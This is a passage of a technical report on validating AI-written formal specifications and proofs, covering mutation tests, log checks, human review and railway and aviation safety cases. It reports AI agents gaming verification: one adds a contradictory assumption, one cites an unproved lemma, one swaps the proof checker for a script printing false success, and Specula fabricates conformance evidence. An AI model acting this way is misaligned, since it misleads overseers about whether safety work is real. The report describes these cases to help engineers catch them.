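| The old bug causes a violation | Missed | Exposed | Exposed | Missed |
| Each step is one event or one reaction | Exposed | Missed | Missed | Exposed |

With the weakened invariant, TLC reports no error even when the dangerous rule is restored. When the takeover is missing from `Next`, changing its condition has no effect. In the other two versions, TLC reports a violation when the bug is restored. This is evidence that the property and the faults are adequate, but it doesn't show that the repair can be built.

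The revision history and issue reports of existing software contain plenty of old bugs. These make realistic tests, and nobody has to invent them. Planting a bug to test the checkers is also an old idea. The Wildfire challenge of 2001 published a TLA+ specification of a protocol for keeping processor caches consistent, with an error deliberately inserted. *TLAPS-Bench* reports finding the error by model checking.

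A check that finds an old bug has been shown only to find that bug, and probably similar ones. A new signalling system has no past bugs to test with, so its engineers would have to use bugs from similar systems.

### Mutation tests

Restoring a bug requires somebody who knows the system's history, but a script can make hundreds of small changes without that information and run TLC after each one.

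The Loyola group built this into the training of *TLA-Prover*, a 20-billion-parameter language model that writes TLA+ specifications. Rewarding every pass would also reward the invariant `TypeOK == TRUE`, which passes for any system. The highest of the group's four grades therefore requires TLC to pass the original invariant and then report a violation after a script negates part of it, reverses a comparison such as `=` or `<=`, or swaps one constant for another. According to the paper, `TRUE` can't meet this condition because no mutation of it makes TLC reject a state.

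The final version of TLA-Prover passed TLC on 9 of 30 problems and reached the highest grade on all nine, so the mutation test rejected none of the solutions that had passed TLC. A version trained by a different method passed TLC on seven problems, and the mutation test rejected one of those solutions.

The nine successes are weaker evidence than they look. Most of TLA-Prover's top-grade answers follow a single template, a small system with an invariant that lists each variable's permitted values. The paper's example is a counter that cycles through 0, 1 and 2, with the invariant that it stays between 0 and 2. TLA+-Bench, from the same group, has a stricter rule that would probably class this invariant as a type check and not count it. TLA-Prover solved two of the three problems in each of mutual exclusion, scheduling and workflows, but none of the three in communication, concurrency or transactions.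 The TLA-Prover paper also acknowledges that an invariant can pass the mutation test and still miss what matters about a protocol.

Version 3 of the controller pair is such a case. Here is what happens when a script reverses each of the three comparisons in its weakened invariant:

| Comparison reversed | Shortest run to a violation |
|---|---|
| `link = "up"` | The link fails, then the backup switches on |
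| `p = "on"` | The primary crashes, then the backup switches on |
| `b = "on"` | None needed, since the starting state already violates it |

TLC reports a violation each time, so the invariant would get the highest score. But the first run in the table shows the hazard, with both controllers on. The script counts this run as a success and discards it, though an engineer who read it would see the problem immediately. Someone should therefore read the counterexamples from a mutation test as well as the score.

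Whether the test exposes a fault also depends on the mutation chosen. In version 2, where the backup never comes on, reversing `p = "on"` in the ordinary `NeverBothOn` gives a formula that TLC still accepts, which exposes the fault, but reversing `b = "on"` gives an immediate violation, which hides it. TLA-Prover's script tries one randomly chosen kind of change per specification. A team that checks a single important model has time to try them all.

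Agarwal and colleagues describe a weak Verus contract that such a test would be unlikely to catch, because the contract does forbid something and most changes to it would produce failures. The problem required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, but GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a contract that forbade only pairs in which both numbers are even, so it accepted (3, 6).

Mutating the model tests whether the property can detect errors. A script might delete a condition from a step, and TLC should then find a violation. If it doesn't, either the property is too weak or the condition was unnecessary. Deleting `link = "up"` from `LinkFails`, for example, changes nothing, because a link that fails twice is still down. Somebody has to determine which undetected mutations are harmless and which expose a weak property, and an assistant can do a first pass. But a script can mutate only what the model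 contains, so this test won't reveal an omission such as late heartbeats.

### Larger bounds

*TLAPS-Bench* reports that, during preparation of its tasks, an agent examined a specification of MongoDB's distributed transactions. The specification was supposed to satisfy snapshot isolation, which requires a transaction to read all its data as of a single moment. But it let one transaction go through two routers, the servers that direct requests to the right part of the database, and use a different read time at each. Earlier model checking had missed this violation because the configuration contained only one router.

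Adding more transactions would never have revealed this error, so what is enlarged matters more than the total size. A reasonable minimum is two of everything the real system may have two of, including two faults of the same kind. If the full combination is too large to search, separate runs can each enlarge one thing.

Comparing the number of states before and after a change to the model helps check whether the change took effect. Adding a component that takes part in the protocol usually multiplies the number of states. If adding a second router leaves the number almost unchanged, the new router probably does nothing in the model, perhaps because a condition still refers to the first router by name.

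The MongoDB error was in the specification, so it doesn't show that the database itself misbehaves. The team found 46 such issues across the specifications it collected, many of which had already been heavily model checked. However, larger bounds can't expose the other kinds of false pass. For example, an invariant that excludes a failed link will still pass when the model has two hundred controllers instead of two.

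### Logs that match too easily

Trace validation can also produce false passes. In the trace specification for the controller pair, a violation of the invariant `i <= Len(Log)` signals a match. An empty log has length 0, so the starting state, where `i` is 1, already violates the invariant. A program that failed to write its log would therefore appear to conform. The comparison script should first check that the log contains a minimum number of lines and at least one of each kind of event.

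The next test is to corrupt a log that matched. Changing `heartbeat` from false to true in one line should make TLC reject the log. If TLC still accepts it, the assistant probably left out the line of the trace specification that compares this field. TLC should also reject the log if the line that records the takeover is duplicated, because the backup in this model can't switch on twice.

Corrupted logs test how strict the comparison is, but not how the code behaves in runs that nobody recorded. Tolmach and Klaus suggest differential fuzzing, in which a script compiles the model into a program, then runs it and the real software on the same random inputs. If the results differ, either the model or the software has an error. This method works best for sequential code.

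An agent may also fabricate the evidence that connects a formal model with the code, as Specula did when it ran on a weaker language model. Editing a log to fit the formal model, for example, could produce a false pass.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

People made errors of this kind long before language models wrote proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, a third verified system that stores data on several servers. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols and found none there. They did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

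| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once |
| The verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal could make IronFleet's verifier accept an incorrect program |
| The layer between the proved code and the outside world | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece |

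One of Chapar's bugs shows how a proof can succeed while relying on a false assumption about faults. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. In the team's test, client A writes "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers a duplicate of A's first message, and the server applies it again. Client C now sees "Reply" under the second key but the old value "NA" under the first. Chapar's proof was supposed to rule out a client seeing an effect without its cause.

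The proofs did achieve something, since the same team found that protocol bugs were common in comparable unverified systems. But most of the problems came from only a few hundred lines of code, all at the edges of the verified part. A toolkit that tested just these edges, with duplicated packets, crashes and partial reads, detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and none was meant for production. The lesson still applies to assistants, because they can write the networking and recovery code around a proved core in minutes. For the controller pair, tests should concentrate on the code that turns network packets into "a heartbeat has arrived", because a proof about `p`, `b` and `lease` assumes that code is correct.

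### Theorems that are true for the wrong reason

A proof removes the need for larger bounds, but a theorem holds only under its assumptions, and anything follows from contradictory assumptions. *TLAPS-Bench* reports that agents exploited this and other shortcuts. One agent added `ASSUME Useful == FALSE` to a ZooKeeper specification, after which the agreement property followed in a single step. Another cited a lemma that every step preserves the invariant, but omitted the lemma's proof. A third replaced the proof checker with a short script that printed "All 214 obligations proved".

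The benchmark protects the theorems from edits and rejects added assumptions and unproved lemmas, precautions that any machine-written proof needs. A fresh copy of the tools then repeats the check in a clean environment, where nothing the agent installed can affect the result.

Contradictory assumptions also arise without cheating. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave eight language models steps from mathematical arguments and asked them to state each step in Lean. One step read, in effect, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, so a faithful translation would be false. Kimina, a model trained for this task, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false conclusion becomes provable. When the step contained 45 instead, Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number.

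A language model may translate a wrong step in an argument into a provable statement, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. To measure it, they took 12,784 steps from correct arguments, altered each to make it wrong, and had a prover try to prove or refute the translations. All four language models trained specifically for translation into Lean often silently corrected wrong steps, and those that were better at translating correct steps did so more often. Four general-purpose language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, silently corrected wrong steps much less often. The method can't detect every unfaithful translation. For example, a translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

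Version 1 of the controller pair contains the same mistake in TLA+, since it models a faulty design with the fault removed. The same remedy applies. Before trusting an assistant with a new design, an engineer can give it the description of a design known to be unsafe. If the resulting check passes, the assistant has corrected the design instead of modeling it as described.

A theorem can also be useless even when its assumptions are sound. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. This requires a single point x where the function's value is at least as great as its value at every y. Swapping the quantifiers leaves only the claim that for every y there is some x with at least as great a value, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. The TLA+ formula `<>SomeoneOn` has much the same defect.

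Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often formal translations of mathematical statements are wrong. Their agent used GPT-5.2, search tools and feedback from Lean to translate 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. (Tolmach and Klaus give 89.5% and 60.5% for the same study.) Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that Lean accepted but the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. If the other 13 and all those the judges accepted were faithful, about 63% of the 227 statements were translated faithfully.

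Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them as faithful. With Lean's error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful statements, but it also raised the number that compiled without being faithful from 9 to 76. Compilation therefore became a less reliable sign of faithfulness, as the share of compiled statements that the judges accepted fell from 83% to 63%.

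Newer assistants seem to make far fewer of these errors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each worked in one attempt without tools, and a judge accepted 83% of the statements from each. A further AI review classed only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors, though it missed about one error in six when the team tested it against human labels. Nobody reviewed the accepted statements, and both language models may have seen the textbooks in training, since they are public. A safety property for an unpublished protocol is a harder test because no textbook states it.

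### One misunderstanding in every artefact

Most of these tests compare one artefact with another, so they can miss an error that all the artefacts share. Suppose an assistant reads "If the heartbeats stop, the backup takes over" and concludes that a primary without heartbeats must have failed. It could then produce all of the following, with `Heartbeat` again meaning that the link is up and the primary is on:

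- The property `b = "on" => ~Heartbeat`, which says that the backup is on only when the heartbeats have stopped.
- The original model, in which the backup takes over when no heartbeat arrives.
- Tests of the code that stop the heartbeats and expect the backup to come on.

The property holds in all seven reachable states, including (on, on, down), where the cable is broken and both controllers are driving the plant. Three other tests also fail to expose this problem: every step in the model occurs, deleting the heartbeat condition from the takeover causes a violation, as a mutation test requires, and the logs match the model because the real backup does wait for the heartbeats to stop.

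Experiments with ordinary programs show that assistants do copy errors from one artefact to another. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 903 faulty C programs, each with a correct statement of its requirement, without mentioning the faults. The models wrote a contract for each program, and a verifier checked the program against it. Because the programs were faulty, the check should fail whenever the contract is faithful to the requirement. However, 185 contracts passed. Of these, 111 were automatically classified as repeating the program's fault and the other 74 as merely too weak. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, 27 of the 33 contracts that passed were classified as repeating the fault.

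Most contracts failed, though often for reasons unrelated to the fault, and only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a contract that described the requirement correctly. The classification agreed only moderately with human reviewers, and the team had turned off the language models' extended reasoning. Rounds of repair didn't reliably reduce the copying. When verification fails on a faulty program, the assistant can't tell whether the contract or the code is wrong, and it can make the failure disappear by changing the contract.

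The order in which a language model writes code and tests also matters. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write both programs and tests, and kept programs with faults that were fairly hard to detect. Tests written after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, while tests written first, from the task description alone, caught 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. Tests written first still missed three-quarters of the faults, so this order removes only one cause of failure.

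One precaution is to have a second assistant do the checking. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested this on three small services with 46 deliberately inserted faults. A verifier without access to the builder's conversation or tests detected more of the faults than those tests did, and it also pointed out ambiguities in the specification. A verifier from a different company added nothing further. Because the original programs were correct, the study mostly measured gaps in the builder's tests, not cases where builder and verifier misread a requirement in the same way.

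Using a different language model seems to help a little when the errors are in the programs themselves. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared twelve language models' solutions to 224 problems. When groups of three or five programs from different models voted on the answer, they achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent. Groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%. This advantage may shrink as assistants improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

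Human programmers have the same weakness. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that people with similar training who work from the same ambiguous specification tend to misread it in the same way. Changing what the reader sees therefore helps more than replacing the reader with another of the same kind. For the controller pair, the property should come from the hazard analysis before any assistant has read the design. A separate session should write the tests from that property, and at least one test should not depend on any text. If a technician unplugs the link on a test rig while the primary is running, both controllers will be on, regardless of what the assistant assumed about heartbeats.

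## What people must review, and how well they do it

Tools can check a proof step or compare a log with a model, but they can't determine whether a property rules out the right danger. A person has to judge that, usually from text an assistant wrote. In experiments, people often misread temporal formulas and tended to approve bad ones. A review should therefore give most people questions they can answer without reading a formula.

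### Seven items in order

Reviewers should follow the order of the table, because approving a later item means little if an earlier one is wrong. If a property permits the hazard, for example, a mutation test only confirms that TLC can detect violations of the wrong property.

| Item | Who can judge it | What they should see | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Properties against hazards | Domain engineer, with a specialist for the formula | Each hazard beside a plain sentence and a few example runs | Restate formulas and generate runs |
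| 2. Faults and environment | Domain engineer and system developer | Every fault in the model, whether it can end, and what each component can observe | Extract the list from the model |
| 3. Abstraction decisions | System developer | The code or design behind each step, and whatever the model omits | List what each step reads and changes |
| 4. Checker configuration and bounds | Formal-methods specialist | The properties TLC really checked, the constants, the constraints and the deadlock setting | Compare the configuration with the approved properties |
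| 5. Conformance evidence | System developer | Which steps the recorded runs exercised, and how the team resolved each mismatch | Replay the logs |
| 6. Deliberate-fault tests | Specialist, with the domain engineer reading the counterexamples | Each change and its result | Make the changes and run TLC |
| 7. Theorem statement and axioms | Specialist | The theorem, every definition it uses and every assumption | Check all the proof steps |

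Two people share the review of the first item. The domain engineer decides whether "the controllers are never both on" rules out the hazard, and the specialist confirms that the formula means the same as the sentence. A restricted form of English can help them work together. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) describes a project that used FRET, a tool that turns structured English into temporal formulas and diagrams. The team found that requirements engineers and formal-methods specialists could both use it without a steep learning curve. This is one team's experience, but it suggests a practical way to divide the work.

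Both should check the properties against the hazard analysis, not the code. An assistant that has read faulty code may copy the fault into the properties, as Wang and colleagues found with C programs.

An automated tool can flag a requirement without being able to determine whether it is wrong. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a tool translated the requirements for a dialysis machine into logic, and a solver found that two were redundant because the others implied them. An engineer who knows the dialysis machine has to determine whether such a requirement is harmless repetition or whether one of the others is stricter than anyone intended.

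For the last item, the specialist needs to read the theorem and the definitions of `Init`, `Next` and the property. In a TLA+ file, the specialist should also search for `ASSUME`, `AXIOM` and `OMITTED`, and for theorems without proofs. In Lean, `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Nobody has to read the proof steps or the inductive invariant. The checker rejects a wrong step, and if the invariant is too weak or false, one of its three conditions fails. A reviewer of the Raft proof could therefore skip all 12 parts of its invariant.

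### A review record for the controller pair

Take the corrected design, in which a network switch records who holds the controlling role. TLC finds four reachable states and no error, and `NeverBothOn` has a valid proof. Suppose that an assistant wrote all of this, and that the team also has logs from 60 runs on a test rig. (The rig and its logs are invented for this example.)

| Item | Finding | Reviewer | Decision |
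|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Properties | `NeverBothOn` and `PlantIsRun` match their hazards, but nothing covers the 500-millisecond limit | Plant engineer, specialist | Accept both properties, reject the list as incomplete |
| 2. Faults | The backup never crashes and the switch never fails | Plant engineer, developer | Reject |
| 3. Abstraction | `PrimaryResumes` asks the switch for permission and turns the primary on in one step, but the code does one after the other | Developer | Reject |
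| 4. Configuration | TLC checked both properties with the agreed fairness, and no constraint cut the search short | Specialist | Accept |
| 5. Conformance | The model matches all 60 logs, but the primary never resumes in any of them | Developer | Reject |
| 6. Deliberate faults | Deleting any of three key conditions causes a violation, after one, two or four steps | Specialist | Accept |
| 7. Theorem | `Spec => []NeverBothOn`, with no added assumptions or missing proofs | Specialist | Accept, but repeat if the model changes |
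| Whole design | Items 1, 2, 3 and 5 are open | All three | Reject |

The specialist found nothing wrong with the formal work. All the objections were about the plant or the code, and the people who raised them didn't need to know TLA+.

The developer's objection to item 3 turns out to be serious. A closer model splits the step in two:

```
PrimaryAsks ==
  /\ p = "off" /\ lease = "primary"
  /\ ok' = TRUE
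  /\ UNCHANGED <<p, b, lease>>

PrimaryResumes ==
  /\ p = "off" /\ ok
  /\ p' = "on" /\ ok' = FALSE
  /\ UNCHANGED <<b, lease>>
```

The new variable `ok` is true while the primary has permission it hasn't yet used. It starts as `FALSE`, and the other steps don't change it. `NeverBothOn` now fails after five steps. The primary stops and then gets permission to resume, but the lease expires and the backup takes over before the primary acts on that permission. An out-of-date check caused the DynamoDB outage in much the same way. One fix is to have the switch renew the lease whenever it gives permission, and let the primary turn on only while the renewed lease lasts.

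### How accurately people read formulas

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can tell what a formula permits. They showed 62 participants positions from a capture-the-flag game, each with a set of rules in signal temporal logic, a language for properties with time limits. The participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers. The average score was 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

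The participants were too ready to approve rules. They usually recognized rules that guaranteed a win, but they usually misjudged those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many looked for one winning plan and stopped there. A reviewer who checks a safety property this way will miss the unsafe runs that the property allows.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who knew the field well were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Most of the others were members of the public who had only just learned the notation, so the 45% probably understates what a specialist could do with a familiar system. On the other hand, the rules were much shorter than a realistic specification.

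*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied people who already knew some linear temporal logic, in which "always" and "eventually" mean the same as `[]` and `<>` in TLA+.

| Group | Wrong when putting formulas into English | Wrong when writing formulas from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

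People made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them, which supports having an assistant write them and a specialist read them. But even the researchers misread about one formula in seven.

A common mistake was to overlook a missing "always". For the controller pair, an assistant might write:

```
(p = "off") => <>(b = "on")
```

Without `[]` in front of the whole formula, this formula applies only to the first state of a run, although it looks like "whenever the primary is off, the backup eventually comes on". The primary is on in the first state, so the formula is true even if the backup never comes on.

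Siu and colleagues also summarize older experiments with Z, another specification language. Students in a specification course interpreted 89% of the symbols correctly, but only 63% of the incomplete operations. In other experiments, trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to familiar things, and years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. A reviewer could easily approve a formula called `NeverBothOn` because of its name, even if an assistant has weakened its definition. Showing reviewers the formula under a neutral name might help.

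### Trusting the assistant too much

Participants in those experiments did not receive AI recommendations, which can make people less careful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. *Waypoint* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who wrote code with an AI assistant introduced more security flaws, yet rated their code as more secure.

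Even an experienced developer may give up a careful review because of a confidently worded summary, as one reported in the survey for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026). This is a single self-report, but assistants routinely attach such summaries to their work.

According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task. Reviewers should therefore see a counterexample, which they can check step by step, before they see an argument that the design is safe. The paper also reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI system's advice reduces over-reliance, so the plant engineer could write down which runs of the controller pair are unacceptable before opening the assistant's list of properties.

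The annotation experiment also suggests making it easy to object to a property. If engineers can reject a property only by supplying a corrected formula, some bad properties will probably get through. They should be able to write "the backup could come on too early here" and leave the formula to somebody else.

### The dispute over human review

Specula is designed to check its generated specifications without human reviewers. *Specula* calls human review of such specifications "not only expensive but also unreliable", but cites no evidence for this. The system still leaves some judgements to its users. For example, if an agent judges that a violation is real but too hard to reproduce reliably, Specula saves the analysis for a person to examine.

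Tolmach and Klaus take the other side. They share the concern about "proofs about models nobody checked, against specifications nobody reviewed". Their example is a queue that several threads use at once. Before proving anything about it, somebody has to decide which property matters, whether memory allocation can fail and which operations are atomic, and a prover will accept any of these choices, even a wrong one.

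Much of the disagreement is about whether the tool has found a bug or found nothing. A bug reproduced by replaying it in the software is real even if nobody reviewed the formal model. When an unreviewed search finds nothing, the result depends entirely on properties, faults and abstractions that nobody has approved.

The charge of unreliability is fair, but unreliable reviewers can still find errors that other checks miss. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, generated specifications in Lean for thousands of programming problems and kept those that passed both tests and AI judges. Experts then reviewed 300 of the problems by hand and found errors in 21. Some of these were in the programs, but 14 errors in total were in the specifications:

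| How the specification error came to light | Number |
|---|---|
| Human review only | 9 |
| Attempts at a proof only | 2 |
| Both | 3 |

The reviewers missed two of the five errors that the proof attempts exposed, which is a poor rate, though five is a very small sample. But they also caught nine errors that would otherwise have remained. In those nine, both versions of the specification contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, so a proof that the versions agree could not have revealed it.

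Other hand-checks have found even more faults. *claimcheck* mentions a benchmark of verified programs whose developers read the specifications and judged about a tenth too weak and another sixth badly translated. All these specifications describe short, self-contained programming tasks, and a distributed control system gives an assistant more to misunderstand.

### Aids for reviewers

#### Restating the formula in plain language

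Replacing symbols with English may not make reviewers much more accurate. Siu and colleagues showed participants rules written as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Studies that ask only for opinions can therefore mislead. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated 70 pairs of programs and specifications for clarity and accuracy. They liked the tool's output, but their ratings don't show whether they would have noticed a wrong specification.

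Claimcheck leaves the comparison with the requirement to a second language model. The method's score is the average of the share of correct formal statements it accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the method scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than a single request to the same model with the same background information. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. For Lean, the method rejected only 88.4% of the wrong statements, while the single request rejected 95.9%. False alarms take up reviewers' time, but missing an error in a safety property is much worse.

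The method caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the wrong statements when the language model that wrote the restatement could also see the requirement, presumably because the restatement echoed the requirement. An assistant that explains a formula to a plant engineer should therefore see the formula and its definitions, but not the hazard analysis. Even then, an error in the restatement can hide an error in the formula, or suggest one that isn't there. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that translating back is not always a reliable test of the original translation. The claimcheck experiments also didn't include human readers, so they can't show how much a restatement helps a person.

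#### Showing example runs

An engineer can judge behaviour from example runs without reading any formula. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it. For the controller pair, labelling just the run in which the primary crashes and no controller ever takes over would decide between `<>SomeoneOn` and `[]<>SomeoneOn`.

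Specialists may also benefit from tools that generate examples from a formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which formalizes a road-safety standard, reports that the team found such a tool useful even though they had backgrounds in logic.

In a follow-up to the capture-the-flag study, however, two groups that had to construct example runs before answering scored 66% and 67%, while a control group scored 62%. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the two groups took about twice as long. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 45% because this task had only two possible answers. People who invent their own examples may concentrate on a few familiar runs and miss the harmful one. It is probably better for a tool to choose the examples, especially runs that the formula only just permits.

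#### Writing a second specification

If two separately written specifications are equivalent, that is some evidence that both are right. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, tried to make the two versions as independent as possible. They had a language model write each specification in two artificial languages, designed so that the model couldn't reuse the structure of one version in the other. A solver then had to prove the two versions equivalent.

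The method reduced shared errors but didn't eliminate them. When both versions were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 21.9% of the time on one set of programming problems and 5.7% on another. For pairs written in a single ordinary language, the figures were 25.2% and 10.1%. Although the method accepted a specification for only about 30% of the tasks in the first set and 9% in the second, by the strictest measure only 44% to 69% of the accepted specifications were correct, depending on the language model and the problems. Dai and colleagues used small, cheap language models, and stronger ones would probably do better.

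Disagreement between the versions may be more useful than agreement. One task asked whether a word or any of its rotations appears inside another word, but didn't say what to do if the first word is empty. Eight of the ten versions in one artificial language required the answer "no", while all ten in the other required "yes". The ambiguity became clear only when the two sets were compared. Two specifications of the controller pair might similarly disagree about whether a backup that is still starting up counts as "on". The plant engineer can settle that by finding out whether a starting controller already sends commands to the equipment.

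#### Asking another language model

AI review can practically be run on every property, but it can both miss errors and reject correct properties. The AI review that Zhang and colleagues used for Lean statements missed about one error in six and approved only 8 of the 12 statements that most human reviewers considered correct. The human reviewers often disagreed, and the AI review agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another. One person's review is therefore also imperfect, which is a reason to have two people review the most important properties separately.

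*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) similarly found, for a different kind of specification, that language models could flag those that probably contained errors but "are not reliable as final decision-makers". For the controller pair, an AI reviewer could be allowed to send a property back to the plant engineer, but not to approve one.

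## Using the results in a safety case

After reviewers accept the properties, the model and the proof, somebody must still decide whether the plant may run. In regulated industries, that decision usually rests on a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The argument divides a broad claim, such as "this signalling system keeps trains apart", into narrower ones until a test report, measurement, inspection or proof can support each one. It also states the assumptions and the remaining doubts.

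A formal result supports only one of the narrower claims. A proof of `NeverBothOn` is evidence about the design of the controller pair. Other evidence has to connect the design to the code and the code to the equipment.

### What a formal result counts for

Authorities judge civil aircraft software against DO-178C. Its supplement DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), covers mathematical evidence. According to NASA's *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, applicants can now get certification credit for formal methods without having to justify them as an alternative to the usual methods. To earn this credit, a formal method must be at least as good as the conventional approach, according to Joyce (2011) in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*. Military Embedded Systems reports that DO-333 addresses three kinds of method: deductive proof, model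 checking and abstract interpretation (a way to calculate all the values a program might produce, with some overestimation). TLAPS proofs, which are deductive, and TLC runs, which are model checking, therefore both belong to recognized categories.

The European rail standard is EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023). It replaced the older EN 50128, and countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. EN 50716 rates techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL):

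| Technique | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods for modelling the software | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof about a software component | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Dynamic analysis and testing of a component | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| AI and machine learning in the software architecture | Not recommended | Not recommended |

A TLA+ result belongs in the first row, even if it is a proof, because the entry for formal proof applies to programs. A team doesn't have to use TLA+ to satisfy the first row. It needs at least one highly recommended modelling technique, and state diagrams would qualify.

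Even a proof about the program wouldn't replace tests. For SIL 3 and 4, each approved combination includes dynamic testing, a measure of how much code the tests covered, and either formal proof or static analysis. According to the introduction to EN 50716, nobody knows how to prove that safety-related software of any real complexity is free of faults, especially specification and design faults. Making proofs easier to produce weakens this statement for design faults, but not for specification faults, since a proof takes the specification as given.

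### Trusting a tool or checking its output

Safety standards also cover the tools that engineers use. IEC 61508, the general standard on which the railways based their approach according to LDRA, sorts them into three classes, and EN 50716 uses the same ones:

| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | It can't affect the executable code | A text editor |
| T2 | It can hide a defect but can't create one | A static analyser |
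| T3 | It can put a defect into the executable code | A compiler |

TLC is a T2 tool if a team uses its clean runs as evidence. The team must then justify the choice of tool, identify how its output could be wrong, and control which version everyone uses. A T3 tool also needs evidence that its output is correct or that something detects any errors. One accepted form of evidence is a check by an independent tool that works on different principles. According to a note in EN 50716, a team could even use an untrusted compiler if it tested and analysed the compiled code thoroughly enough and repeated this after every compilation.

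Aviation makes the same distinction. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, gives guidance on the evidence for qualification. Formal-methods tools had rarely been qualified, so NASA commissioned trial qualifications of two of them, including the model checker Java PathFinder. A related project carried out a trial qualification of another model checker, Kind 2.

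Model checkers are hard to qualify because they are large programs. Instead, a model checker can write out a proof of its result for a much smaller program to check, so that only the smaller program has to be highly trusted. The railways already do something similar with track data, using a second set of tools to validate the result of the first, as Michael Leuschel describes in a talk summarized in *LPOP* (2020).

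A language model could hardly qualify by the ordinary route. EN 50716 requires every T2 or T3 tool to have a specification or manual that clearly defines its behaviour. The team must also give evidence that each new version is unlikely to contain significant new faults, and no developer can currently give such evidence for a language model. A team can therefore rely on an assistant's work only to the extent that something else would catch its errors.

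### Proofs, models and properties

How much other checks would catch depends on what the assistant writes:

| The assistant writes | What can catch an error | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | The proof checker | Very little, if the checker is sound and the theorem is right |
| A model | Recorded runs of the code, and reviewers | A missing fault, or two events merged into one step |
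| A property | People who compare it with the hazard | A formula that permits the hazard |

A team that uses a proof in a safety case has to justify relying on the checker, but it can ignore who or what wrote the steps. An untrusted assistant can therefore write proofs at any safety level.

TLC doesn't give a model the same protection. It checks the model against the properties, and the model that merged the lease's expiry with the primary's shutdown passed. Such an error hides a defect, as an error in a T2 tool would. If an assistant or a code generator then writes the controller's program from the model, the error can reach the equipment, and the work needs the kind of evidence required for a T3 tool.

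Properties need the most care, because every later check relies on their being correct. A supplier should class an assistant that writes them as T2, even though the examples of T1 include requirements tools that generate no code. The properties determine which defects TLC can reveal, so a wrong one has the same effect as an error in a T2 tool.

When a tool replaces manual work, EN 50716 allows the team to establish the integrity of the tool's output through the same steps it would apply to a person's work. A property written by a language model would then go through the same review as one written by a junior engineer. The safety case should cite this review as the evidence and acknowledge how often people misread formulas.

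### Who may approve the work

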